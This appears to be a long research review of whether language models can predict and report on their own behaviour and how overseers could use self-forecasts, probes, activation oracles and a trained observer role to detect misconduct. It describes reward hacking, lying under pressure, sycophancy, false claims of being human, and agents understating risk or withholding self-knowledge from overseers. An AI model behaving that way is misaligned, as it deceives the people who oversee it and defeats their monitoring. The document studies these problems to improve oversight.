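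Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns its accuracy on familiar topics by seeing its results, much as an outside observer would. An overseer who saw those results could learn it too. When a model predicts its own consistency, it comes closer to reading its own state, and the models learned to do this earlier in training and could do it on any topic. But an overseer can measure consistency without a forecast by asking the same question several times. For a long agentic task, that would require several complete runs, so a forecast could save a lot of computing.

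Confident errors are common enough to matter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured how often a model's repeated answers agreed and whether the majority answer was correct. The correlation between the two was positive in all twelve combinations of model and test but never above 0.6. For one small model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, half of the answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong. GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers on those questions, but its consistency predicted correctness less well than any other model's.

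A model's stated confidence may be a better guide to whether its answer is right than agreement among repeated answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and had them state their confidence along with each answer. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers. The models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are imprecise. Stating confidence along with an answer is also easier than forecasting success before producing one.

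The results of Yax and colleagues mean that a trained forecaster is least reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where it would be most useful to an overseer. It may send answers the model is unsure of to a reviewer but let through errors the model is confident about. The study tested small, compressed models that answered without written reasoning, and larger models that reason may behave differently. The training also left the models unable to answer the questions, so a developer using this method would need to run the forecaster separately from the model doing the work.

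### Abilities that models deny

Financial researchers often test language models by having them "predict" past events, which is a fair test only if the model does not already know what happened. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether researchers can rely on models to say what they know in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They collected 2,226 facts about US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. One prompt asked the model to choose the correct value from three or four options. Another listed each value twice, once as something the model claims to know and once as a guess.

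To measure knowledge, Qian and colleagues left out economic figures and share prices that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 was right on 76% of the remaining 1,340 facts, where guessing would score about 27%. It claimed to know only 38% of the full set. The paper's breakdown by period implies that it claimed to know about 45% of the 1,340, which is still far below its accuracy on them.

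GPT-5's claims were still informative, since it was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it claimed not to know. But the second group made up more than 40% of its correct answers, so a tester who believed its claims of ignorance would greatly underestimate what it could do. For example, when asked for Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, it chose "I do not know" and then guessed the exact figure, $55.51.

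Some of this gap may come from the meaning of "know". A model that is 60% sure of a figure could reasonably answer that it doesn't know it, and the options didn't include degrees of confidence. The gap was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 got 59% right but claimed to know only 5%. Two small Qwen models erred the other way, claiming to know about 70% of the facts but getting only 36–37% right.

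The prompt's wording changed GPT-5's claims to know the outcome far more than its accuracy. Qian and colleagues also asked it to predict each value, first without a date and then with an instruction to answer as if it were the end of the previous month. The instruction cut its claims to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. GPT-5 may have been following the instruction to play a role. When a developer asks a model about dangerous abilities, a prompt that assigns a role could likewise change the model's answers without changing its abilities.

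Models' estimates of their general capability may also be outdated. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reports quick tests in which recent OpenAI and Anthropic models could name their family but not their version, unless the system prompt told them. They also underestimated their capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and the lower-tier Haiku 5.5 predicted similar scores for themselves on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

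Variengien then gave models web access and let them write code to test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came when a model worked out how recent its knowledge was and concluded that it must be newer than it had assumed. Variengien suggests that models base their view of themselves more on what they have read about older models than on their own behaviour. If so, the underestimate should be largest when progress is fastest. Asking about "capable AI systems" instead of "you" would not correct it, because the model's knowledge of such systems would be equally out of date.

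This is compatible with the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found. They asked models about particular tasks, and their newest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were about a year older than Variengien's. A model could underrate its overall ability and still overestimate its chance of fixing a bug that looks easier than it is.

Developers might instead ask a model to point out its own weaknesses. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question they would probably get wrong, and to supply the correct answer. Nearly all wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. The request is close to contradictory, since a model that can supply the answer should also be able to pick it from a list. None of the models objected to this. The result is weak evidence about whether a model could name a subject it is bad at, but it resembles the trouble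 Claude Opus 5 had writing requests that it would refuse.

### Answering or handing over

A model's choices can also reveal its confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted a method from research on animals, which cannot state a probability but can decline a trial they find difficult. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's score by either answering a hard question or passing it to a teammate. A record of earlier questions shows how good the teammate is. Ackerman had already tested the model on every question and could check whether it delegated the ones it tended to get wrong.

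A model could play fairly well by judging how hard a question looks. Ackerman therefore controlled for question features such as topic and length and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. That estimate serves the same purpose as a generic question. After these controls, the correlation between having answered a question correctly before and choosing to answer it in the game was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Newer models tended to do better, though few showed a clear effect on all four sets.

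The models often relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more when a factual question asked for a number, even though they did better than average on those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have got alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

A poor score in this game can have several causes, because the choice depends on the model's confidence, its estimate of the teammate's ability and its willingness to delegate. OpenAI's models almost always answered too many questions themselves, and some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, tries to separate willingness from confidence. Grok 3 delegated far too much, but its choices still reflected which questions it could answer on all four question sets, so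 changing its threshold for delegating could improve its decisions.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game is closer to a prediction of behavior. Ackerman tells a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to predict what it would have said. Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral prompt, in which the model was told that its answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but the best achieved only about half the possible increase. Some may have succeeded by adding randomness to their choices. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 had results on both sets of questions that did not fit any of the simpler strategies Ackerman considered.

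A stated percentage gives an overseer more information than a choice does. The overseer can compare it with past results, correct it and set their own threshold, while each choice in the game is only a yes or a no. But percentages and claims can change with the wording of the question, and an agent can give an accurate percentage without acting on it. If it predicts a 20% chance of success and starts the task anyway, the forecast helps only if someone else reads it in time. Overseers who rely on an agent to stop and ask for help need to know how it decides whether to proceed.

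Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions about contracts closely followed their stated chances of success, which suggests that these percentages can predict choices. However, each model gave its percentage just before its decision in the same reply, so writing the number may have influenced the choice. Asking one copy of the agent for a percentage and offering another copy the chance to hand the task to a person would avoid this. If the percentages separate successes from failures, the overseer can use them to assign tasks even when the agent never hands anything over. Otherwise, the overseer needs another way to decide which tasks go to a person.

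## Training models to predict themselves, and the dispute over privileged access

An agent may gain by understating its own risk, while an outside forecaster usually has no such incentive. If the outsider predicts the agent's behavior equally well from the same data, overseers can use the outsider and avoid the conflict of interest. If the agent has privileged access to information about itself, overseers have to weigh the extra accuracy against the chance of a biased answer, so they need to know how large the advantage is as well as whether it exists.

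Outsiders can usually predict a released model's behaviour about as well as the model itself can. But a model might have useful information about itself that it has not learned to report. Researchers have tested this by training models on records of their own behaviour.

### A model and an outsider trained on the same facts

Much of the later work responds to an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) in *Looking Inward*. They asked a model a question and recorded its answer. They then posed the same question as a hypothetical, asked the model for some property of the answer it would give, such as the second character, and fine-tuned it to name that property correctly.

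One of the researchers' questions lists Laos, Peru and Fiji and asks for the next country, and the model answers "Togo". The training example asks what the second character of the model's response would be, and the correct reply is "o". The model may not write anything before it replies, so it has to work out both "Togo" and its second letter internally. If the researchers had asked for the whole answer, the model could have succeeded by ignoring the hypothetical wording and answering the question.

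Memorising such examples does not help much with a new prompt, such as the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would continue with "Fuji" should predict "u" as the second letter, while one that would continue with "Everest" should predict "v". An outsider has to know which mountain this particular model would name. Guessing common letters will sometimes succeed too, so Binder and colleagues also scored a rule that always gives the most common answer for that type of question.

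The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples, using six datasets for training and six others for testing. They then trained a second model on the same number and mix of facts about the first model. The first model's behaviour had shifted slightly during its own training, so the second model learned from the shifted behaviour.

| Model to predict | Itself, before training | Itself, after training | Outsider trained on the same facts |
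|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Before training, the models did about as well as the simple rule. After training, each predicted itself 13 to 17 percentage points better than the outsider did. Because both models had this advantage, it can't be explained by one being the better predictor in general. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. But GPT-3.5's advantage over outsiders was only 0.8 points, so the effect varies a lot between models.

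The trained models also learned information that their training data did not contain. Suppose a model that continues a list of animals outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect forecast of the second character would give "a" a 70% chance. The training examples recorded only the most likely answer, not how often the others came up. Yet on the animal task, training Llama to predict itself cut the average gap between its forecasts and its real frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while training an outside model on the same facts cut the gap only to 21.3. Llama's results on other properties were weaker.

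Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new hypothetical questions. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about its ethical stance, such as whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option, the figures were 76% and 24%. A model that had only memorised facts about its old behaviour should have kept predicting the old answers. Later papers on self-explanation also report that trained explanations can change when the model's behaviour does.

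These results cover short answers. The trained models could not predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, and they did not improve consistently on less closely related tests of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates its answer internally and then identifies the property, which would explain why long outputs are hard to predict. Newer models can work through much longer problems without writing out their reasoning, so they might predict longer outputs better, though not when their behaviour depends on files they have not opened yet.

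### Whether a similar model would do as well

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and learned from different data, so GPT-4o might predict Llama badly just because the two models are so different. A near-copy of Llama might predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this possibility in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 open models without training them further.

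They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, so that one is grammatical and the other is not. For each pair, they measured a model's preference directly by comparing the probabilities that it would write each sentence. They also asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English. They then checked how closely each model's answers tracked its own probabilities and those of every other model.

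Song and colleagues found that models' answers tracked the probabilities of closely related models, including versions that differed only in their random starting point, about as well as their own. A model that can look up its own probabilities should track them better than those of a close relative. Across all pairs, the more alike two models were, the better one model's answers predicted the other's probabilities. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, led to the same conclusion.

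This weakens Binder and colleagues' main comparison, because beating a very different model does not prove special access, but it does not refute their finding that a model can learn to predict itself. Song and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning them, and Binder's models also did poorly at the task before training. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) adds that Song and colleagues base their conclusion on null results, which do not rule out a small effect. Similarity between models is also a weaker explanation for the results of the test with changed behaviour, though a near-copy given the same extra training might have predicted the new behaviour equally well.

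To reconcile the findings, Lindsey (2026) suggests in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models do predict themselves better than they predict other models, because they can use their own learned concepts, but that the experiments do not show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

If prediction accuracy depends on how similar two models are, an overseer could ask a near-copy of the agent to predict its behavior, though the copy may share the agent's incentive to avoid scrutiny. A version from before the agent's final training might be a better choice. In Song and colleagues' grammar test, models that differed only in whether they had been trained to follow instructions predicted each other about as well as they predicted themselves. But later training probably changes an agent's behavior much more than its grammar, so overseers would have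 to test how well the earlier version predicts that behavior.

### What it costs an outsider to find out

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The paper compares meeting a weaker definition to a patient reading their own temperature off a thermometer, which anyone else in the room could also do.

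Their test also concerns temperature, though here it means the setting that controls how random a language model's output is. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting was, they nearly always answered "high" if they had been asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" if they had been asked for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and no better than chance.

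This experiment shows that a correct self-description is not enough to prove introspection. It does not overturn Binder's result, which the paper cites as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models. But self-forecasts like these have limited practical use, because an overseer who can run the model could ask it for the next country, get "Togo" and read off the second letter with about as much computation as a self-forecast takes. A self-forecast saves computation only when the behaviour itself takes a lot of computation to produce, as in a coding task with hundreds of steps, and the trained models have shown the least ability to predict themselves on such tasks.

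### When the prompt gives the answer away

A model can also appear to have privileged access to its internal state when anyone could infer that state from the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two experiments in which models learned from a few examples to predict labels calculated from their own internal activity.

The first, by Ji-An and colleagues, used short accounts of everyday acts, some of them unethical. In one version, the labels came from the main patterns of variation in the model's activity. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's initial representation of each word, before it had processed the words in context, and the classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In another version, the labels came from activity related to ethical judgements. When Singh and colleagues first shuffled the ethical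 labels to break this link to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

In the second experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false claims, such as one implying that the capital of France is Rome. The labels described how strongly each competing belief showed up in the model's activity. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted one set of these labels with 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B itself. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on simple cues such as how common a name is.

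These controls refute the claim that the two experiments demonstrated privileged access, but they leave Binder and colleagues' result standing, because there the outsider had the same facts and still did worse. Singh and colleagues accept that this result is consistent with privileged access, but argue that introspection in a stronger sense also requires the model to represent something about its own internal state. A model that simulates its answer to the question about countries may only be doing its usual computation. The distinction matters for the theory of machine self-knowledge but not much for oversight, since a forecast produced by simulation is as useful as an equally accurate one produced by self-inspection.

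Experiments with injected concepts avoid the problem of clues in the prompt. Researchers add a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it notices anything. In Lindsey's tests, some Claude models detected the injection some of the time, with few false alarms. Singh and colleagues found the same result in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, but these models also reported an injection when only the prompt had pushed them towards the concept, and they could not reliably tell the two cases apart. The evidence was mixed by late 2026, because some models react to changes in their internal activity but may only be detecting that something is unusual.

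### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) argue in *Me, Myself, and π* that released models already have privileged access. They tested models including GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on four kinds of task. A model had to predict a particular word of its own answer, predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would favour after reasoning, work out which of several similar prompts had produced its text, and write clues from which a fresh copy of itself could guess a secret word. On average, models did better at these tasks for themselves than other models did for them. If there were no real advantage, a gap that large would arise about 2% of the time.

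This is evidence against the view that models need special training to predict themselves. It is weaker evidence on whether an overseer should ask the model, because the outsiders had no records of its past behaviour to learn from. The study also compares each model with an average of other models, while an overseer could choose the best one, and the comparison does not control for similarity between models. The clue game adds little evidence because every model scored above 90%.

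The ethical dilemmas come closest to the forecast an overseer would want, because the model has to predict the result of a longer computation. GPT-5.2 gave its immediate view of each dilemma, predicted what it would think after reasoning, and then reasoned and gave its final view. The prediction was closer to the final view than the immediate view was. The model may have foreseen where its reasoning would lead, but the measure heavily penalises confident errors, so a model that simply became more cautious when asked to predict would also score better.

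The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations supports the same conclusion. It held even when the substitute explanations came from a stronger model. It also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write reasoning before they answer, so access to hidden reasoning text cannot fully explain it.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Most of these experiments use only a few kinds of question. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a broader test with nine kinds, based on problems in mathematics, coding, safety and fairness:

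- whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer
- how likely an edit is to change it
- which of three edits is most likely to change it
- which part of the prompt affects the answer most
- how likely the model is to answer correctly
- how confident it is in its answer
- how often some feature, such as a particular keyword, would appear in its output
- what its full output would be
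- what edit would change its answer

Strong models make simple mistakes when predicting their own behavior. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem, but when researchers added a short misleading statement, it answered 622 in nine out of ten attempts. When asked whether the statement would change its answer, the model predicted that it would not. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but used them in one of five attempts.

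Plain accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare, so Zeng and colleagues subtract from each model's score the score of a dummy predictor that always gives the model's most common answer or average rate. They call the result skill. It is 0 for a model that does no better than the dummy, and its maximum is 1. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147.

The researchers then trained three smaller models with reinforcement learning. They rewarded forecasts that matched the model's recorded behaviour and added a bonus for replies in the right format. The table shows skill before and after training on a mixture of question types.

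| Model | All nine types, before | After | Seven types, before | After | Share of the raw-score gain due to better answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | +0.092 | −0.104 | 0.000 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.108 | +0.120 | −0.013 | −0.002 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.080 | +0.127 | −0.027 | −0.001 | 38% |

The seven-type columns, calculated from Zeng and colleagues' results for each type, leave out the two question types that ask the model to write an output or an edit. The dummy scores zero on those two, so any success on them counts in full and raises the overall average. On the other seven types, the trained models scored almost exactly the same as the dummy, so an overseer who knew only how often each behaviour occurred would have predicted the models' behaviour about as well.

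The results behind this average varied by task. All three trained models beat the dummy at choosing which of three edits was most likely to change their answer, but did worse than the dummy at predicting whether a single edit would change it. GPT-OSS had beaten the dummy on the single-edit task before training. Much of the improvement for GPT-OSS and Llama came from giving replies in a usable format. Before training, GPT-OSS sometimes ran out of space while reasoning and never answered. Usable replies help an overseer, but giving more of them does not mean that the model knows itself better.

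Some of the training carried over to other types of question. Llama often improved on several types after training on one. When models were trained only on long conversations, where they had to predict how a judge would score their conduct after a change, Llama and GPT-OSS improved on the short questions but Qwen got worse. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers did not transfer reliably. Blandfort and Pawar report that fine-tuning on a model's own record produced only narrow gains.

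Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. After training on how likely an edit was to change the answer, Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. But Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted their own behaviour better than the other did. Qwen scored 0.129 on its own behaviour, while GPT-OSS scored 0.067 at predicting Qwen. GPT-OSS scored 0.125 on its own behaviour, while Qwen scored 0.085 at predicting GPT-OSS. The predictor's general ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

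*Would this change your answer?* repeats Binder and colleagues' comparison on a similar question, using unexpected behaviour found in ordinary prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that picks a random number, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error once in 30 attempts. The training examples ask a model whether an edit like this would change its behaviour.

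The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 such examples about themselves, and trained each on the same number about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The training still improved Qwen's predictions on a question it had not covered, which was whether Qwen's answer would change if a user's stated opinion were removed from the prompt. Before training, Qwen almost always predicted a change. Afterwards, it had a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, compared with 67% and 12% for Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same transcripts but had no such training. On new cases of unexpected behaviour, however, the trained models did not clearly beat Opus.

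The outsider did worse in Binder and colleagues' study but not in this one, perhaps because the studies asked different kinds of questions. The second letter of an answer depends on an arbitrary choice of word, which a model can simulate but an outsider can hardly guess. To predict the effect of an edit, a model would have to simulate two long answers and compare them, while a good outsider can often see why the edit should matter. Most questions about misconduct are more like the question about edits. The dispute isn't settled, though, because *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports that a model learning to report on its own conduct has an advantage over outside models.

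### Information that the model does not state

Overseers can also try to forecast a model's behavior from its internal activity, without asking it anything. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict what a model would eventually do. These probes are simple classifiers whose input is the model's internal activity, recorded as it read the end of the prompt and before it had written anything.

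For example, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between two statements about osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone. It wrote a short explanation first, and the opening words fitted either statement. On questions like this, the probe predicted the final choice better than chance before the explanation began, though its accuracy varied widely between sets of questions.

Ashok and May therefore had the probe make a prediction only when its confidence was above a threshold. As in the KnowNo robot system, they used examples with known outcomes to set the threshold, choosing the confidence above which the probe was right at least 90% of the time. When they tested whether the probe could predict a model's refusals on a set of harmful and harmless requests, it made predictions for 83% of the requests, and more than 90% of those predictions were correct. A probe often needed fewer than 1,000 training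 examples. A later version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on such probes cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by 91%.

The probes did worse when the model wrote longer outputs. They were confident in only about 4% of cases when predicting whether the model would be sure of its answer. They also could not predict whether an answer would be wrong, which Ashok and May attribute to missing knowledge, since a model that has learned something false may contain nothing that marks it as false.

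These results mean that a model can contain information about its future behaviour that it does not report. A model that forecasts itself poorly may still have the information, but it may not have learned to put it into words, or may have a reason to leave it out. A probe does not depend on what the model writes, so an agent cannot fool it just by giving a low number. But the overseer needs access to the model's internals and enough recorded outcomes to train the probe, and examples of serious misconduct may be too rare for that. Singh and colleagues' controls suggest also testing a classifier that reads only the prompt. If it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as the probe does, the overseer doesn't need the model's internals.

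*Would this change your answer?* made a similar comparison with three more general tools, which describe a model's internal activity in words or as a list of active concepts. Opus 4.8 predicted which edits would change Gemma's behaviour from the transcript, with or without one of the tools. Its AUROC was 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The tools' output contained some clues, but Opus could already find most of them in the transcript. Ashok and May's probes had an easier task because they were trained on recorded outcomes of the exact behaviour they had to predict. An overseer could not train such a probe for a kind of misconduct that nobody has recorded yet.

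## Training a model to report on its own conduct

In most of the self-prediction experiments, researchers asked models about small properties of an answer, such as its second letter. An overseer is more likely to want to know whether an agent cheated on a test, lied to a user or changed its answer to please someone. A model may answer such questions wrongly because it lacks accurate information about its own behaviour or because it withholds that information. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* addresses the first problem by rewarding a model for being right about its own behaviour. Confession training and similar methods address the second by rewarding it for admitting what it did.

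### The observer role

The introspective oversight project added a second role, the observer, to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer runs on the same neural network as the assistant. An overseer can pause a conversation at any point and ask the observer about the assistant, which the observer describes in the third person. The assistant never sees the question or the reply, so asking doesn't affect the rest of the conversation.

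The observer can give a self-forecast before the assistant replies, or a self-report afterwards. Developers train assistants to be helpful and agreeable as well as accurate, so the researchers wanted a separate part that they could reward for accuracy alone.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on nearly 50,000 question-and-answer examples, half of them forecasts and half reports. To make the forecasts, the researchers had Qwen respond to each prompt five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote questions whose answers had to fit at least four of the five responses. In one example, the prompt is a word problem about rowing speeds, and the question is what phrase the assistant will open with. With five responses, the observer learns what the assistant usually does rather than what it happened to do once.

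For the reports, the researchers gave Qwen a hidden instruction to adopt one of 500 traits, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator. Haiku then wrote a question and answer about each response, such as whether it had followed the user's formatting request. The observer learned from these examples without seeing the hidden instruction. Haiku sometimes mixed up the responses, and about 15% of its answers quoted text that appeared only in a different response.

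In a second stage, reinforcement learning taught the observer to reason before answering. Some questions asked how often the assistant would show a behaviour after a specific edit to the prompt. The researchers ran the edited prompt ten times and used the Brier score to reward forecasts close to the measured rate. Other questions asked the observer to pick Qwen's likely response from descriptions of what Qwen and four other models had done. Knowing how AI assistants generally behave is not enough to answer these, because every option describes something a real assistant did.

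All the training answers describe Qwen as it was before training, so if training changes the assistant, the observer learns to describe the original model instead of the current one. Both stages therefore alternated with on-policy distillation, in which the assistant writes ordinary responses and training pulls its word probabilities back towards those of the original model. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little.

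The assistant's behaviour still drifted. The researchers collected new responses to 120 of the training prompts. These responses were shorter, and only about 70% of the forecast answers and 34% of the report answers still fitted them. The 34% figure probably overstates the drift, because each report described one response and might not have fitted another response from the original model either.

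### How well it detects misconduct

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct that its training had not covered. Unless stated otherwise, the transcripts came from the original Qwen, so the observer was reviewing the work of a slightly different version of itself.

| Method | Who or what answers | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---:|
| Observer | The separate role trained into Qwen | 0.907 |
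| Same approach without a separate role | The assistant, trained to report on itself | 0.877 |
| Honesty training | The assistant, trained on examples of honest answers | 0.864 |
| Transcript monitor | GLM-5.3, a larger outside model | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | A model trained to read Qwen's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Follow-up question | The assistant as released | 0.776 |

If the scores for bad and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.907 means an overseer would catch about 55% of bad cases at a 4% false-alarm rate, compared with 34% using the transcript monitor and 25% using the follow-up question. Real scores may not follow such curves, but an improvement of this size would matter to a company with few reviewers.

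The observer's lead over honesty training is less secure. The honesty-trained assistant improved from 0.864 to 0.884 when the researchers also prompted it to tell the truth in a marked part of its reply. The next table compares this version with the observer on each test.

| Test | Items | What the method must judge | Observer | Honesty training plus prompt |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Sycophancy | 1,500 | Would the assistant's moral verdict change if the user had not given an opinion? | 0.863 | 0.868 |
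| Lying under pressure | 146 | Did it give an answer it believed false when the user mentioned a harmful purpose? | 0.814 | 0.835 |
| Reward hacking | 40 | Should a coding agent's next action go ahead? | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| False claims | 400 | Did it lie about being human or having run code? | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Value leakage | 262 | Would an irrelevant consequence, such as a donation, shift its numerical estimate, and which way? | 0.890 | 0.767 |

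Without the value-leakage test, both methods would average 0.91. That test requires predicting how a change to the prompt would affect the assistant's answers. The observer had practised predicting Qwen's behaviour and the honesty-trained assistant had not, so the observer's training should help most on this test.

The reward-hacking result is based on very few cases. The 40 items are the first cheating action and an earlier harmless action from each of 20 ImpossibleBench runs. The gap between 0.985 and 0.965 amounts to 8 of the 400 possible pairs of a cheating and a harmless item.

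These scores also depend on reading the exact probability that a model gives to each permitted answer. When the models instead reasoned and wrote down a percentage, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.822. Reinforcement learning, the second training stage, had raised the observer's score on this version from 0.719, so it taught the observer to reason better about the assistant. But after the supervised stage alone, the observer scored about 0.90 without reasoning, so an overseer would currently do better to use the supervised observer without reasoning.

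The researchers attribute part of the observer's advantage to privileged access, because two larger outside models trained on the same data did much worse. They report mean AUROCs of 0.684 for Inkling-Small and 0.647 for Nemotron 3 Super, though their detailed results for Inkling-Small reach only 0.663. The false-claims test weakens this comparison. The transcript shows the assistant claiming to be human, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 without special training, but Inkling-Small scored at most 0.627 and Nemotron at most 0.599. Lack of access to Qwen's internals can't explain failures on such an easy test, so the two models probably learned the observer's task badly. Training GLM-5.3 on the same data would give a fairer comparison.

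The benefit of a separate role is also uncertain. The version that trained the assistant to report on itself scored 0.03 lower, but its training also left out the multiple-choice questions and used no distillation during reinforcement learning. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

### Forecasts and activation oracles

The observer was much weaker at forecasting. In a separate test, each method received only the user's prompt and answered multiple-choice questions about the response Qwen would write. One question gave four options for how Qwen would begin its reply to a request for a joke.

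| Method | Topic | Opening words | Firm or hedged | Example or value named | Format | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Activation oracle | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Observer | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Follow-up question to the assistant | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

About three-quarters of the observer's improvement over asking the assistant came from predicting the format of the response. The observer was no better than the assistant at predicting whether the assistant would commit to an answer or hedge, and of the five questions, this was the closest to one about conduct. None of the questions was about misconduct, so the result is weak evidence of how well the observer would predict cheating.

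Results from the value-leakage test hint that models may sometimes find it easier to forecast a bias than to report one. Half of the test's questions asked how the assistant's estimates would shift if the user added an irrelevant consequence. The other half started from a prompt that already contained one and asked how the estimates would shift without it. Scores were generally lower on the second half, and the researchers suggest that models are more willing to predict a future bias than to acknowledge one in an answer they have already given.

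The best forecaster in the table, the activation oracle, is a language model that takes another model's internal activity as input and answers questions about it in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *Activation Oracles* on a model they had trained to get users to guess a secret word without the model saying it. The oracle revealed both the model's goal and the word, "tree". Unlike the probes that predict a single behaviour, an oracle can answer questions that nobody anticipated when training it.

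An activation oracle's answers are hard to check. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently made things up when pushed for details. An oracle can also reconstruct the nearby text from the model's internal activity and answer from that text alone, without using anything else the activity contains. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes partial remedies, such as feeding the oracle activity from several layers of the network and training it on the model's own outputs.

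Text reconstruction could explain the oracle's success at forecasting Qwen. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it could infer the user's prompt and then predict its own response. It was also trained to predict Qwen's responses, a task that made up a fifth of its training data. An overseer might not mind how the oracle reached the right answer, but the oracle's score is not good evidence that it read a plan inside the assistant.

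### A side effect on the assistant

After the observer training, the assistant itself became easier to monitor. The researchers rebuilt the five misconduct tests with transcripts from the retrained assistant and found that every other method improved on average, though most got worse at spotting reward hacking and false claims. The follow-up question's average score rose the most, from 0.776 to 0.892, almost matching the observer's 0.899. The activation oracle rose from 0.796 to 0.849, and GLM-5.3 from 0.828 to 0.848.

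The researchers offer three explanations. The assistant's behaviour may have changed in ways that make misconduct more visible in the transcript, the observer's ability to report may have spread to the assistant, or the assistant's internal activity may have become easier to decode. GLM-5.3, which is given only the transcript, improved only slightly, which is some evidence against the first explanation. The sycophancy test gives some support to the third, because the oracle's score rose from 0.638 to 0.829 after observer training but only to 0.639 after honesty training.

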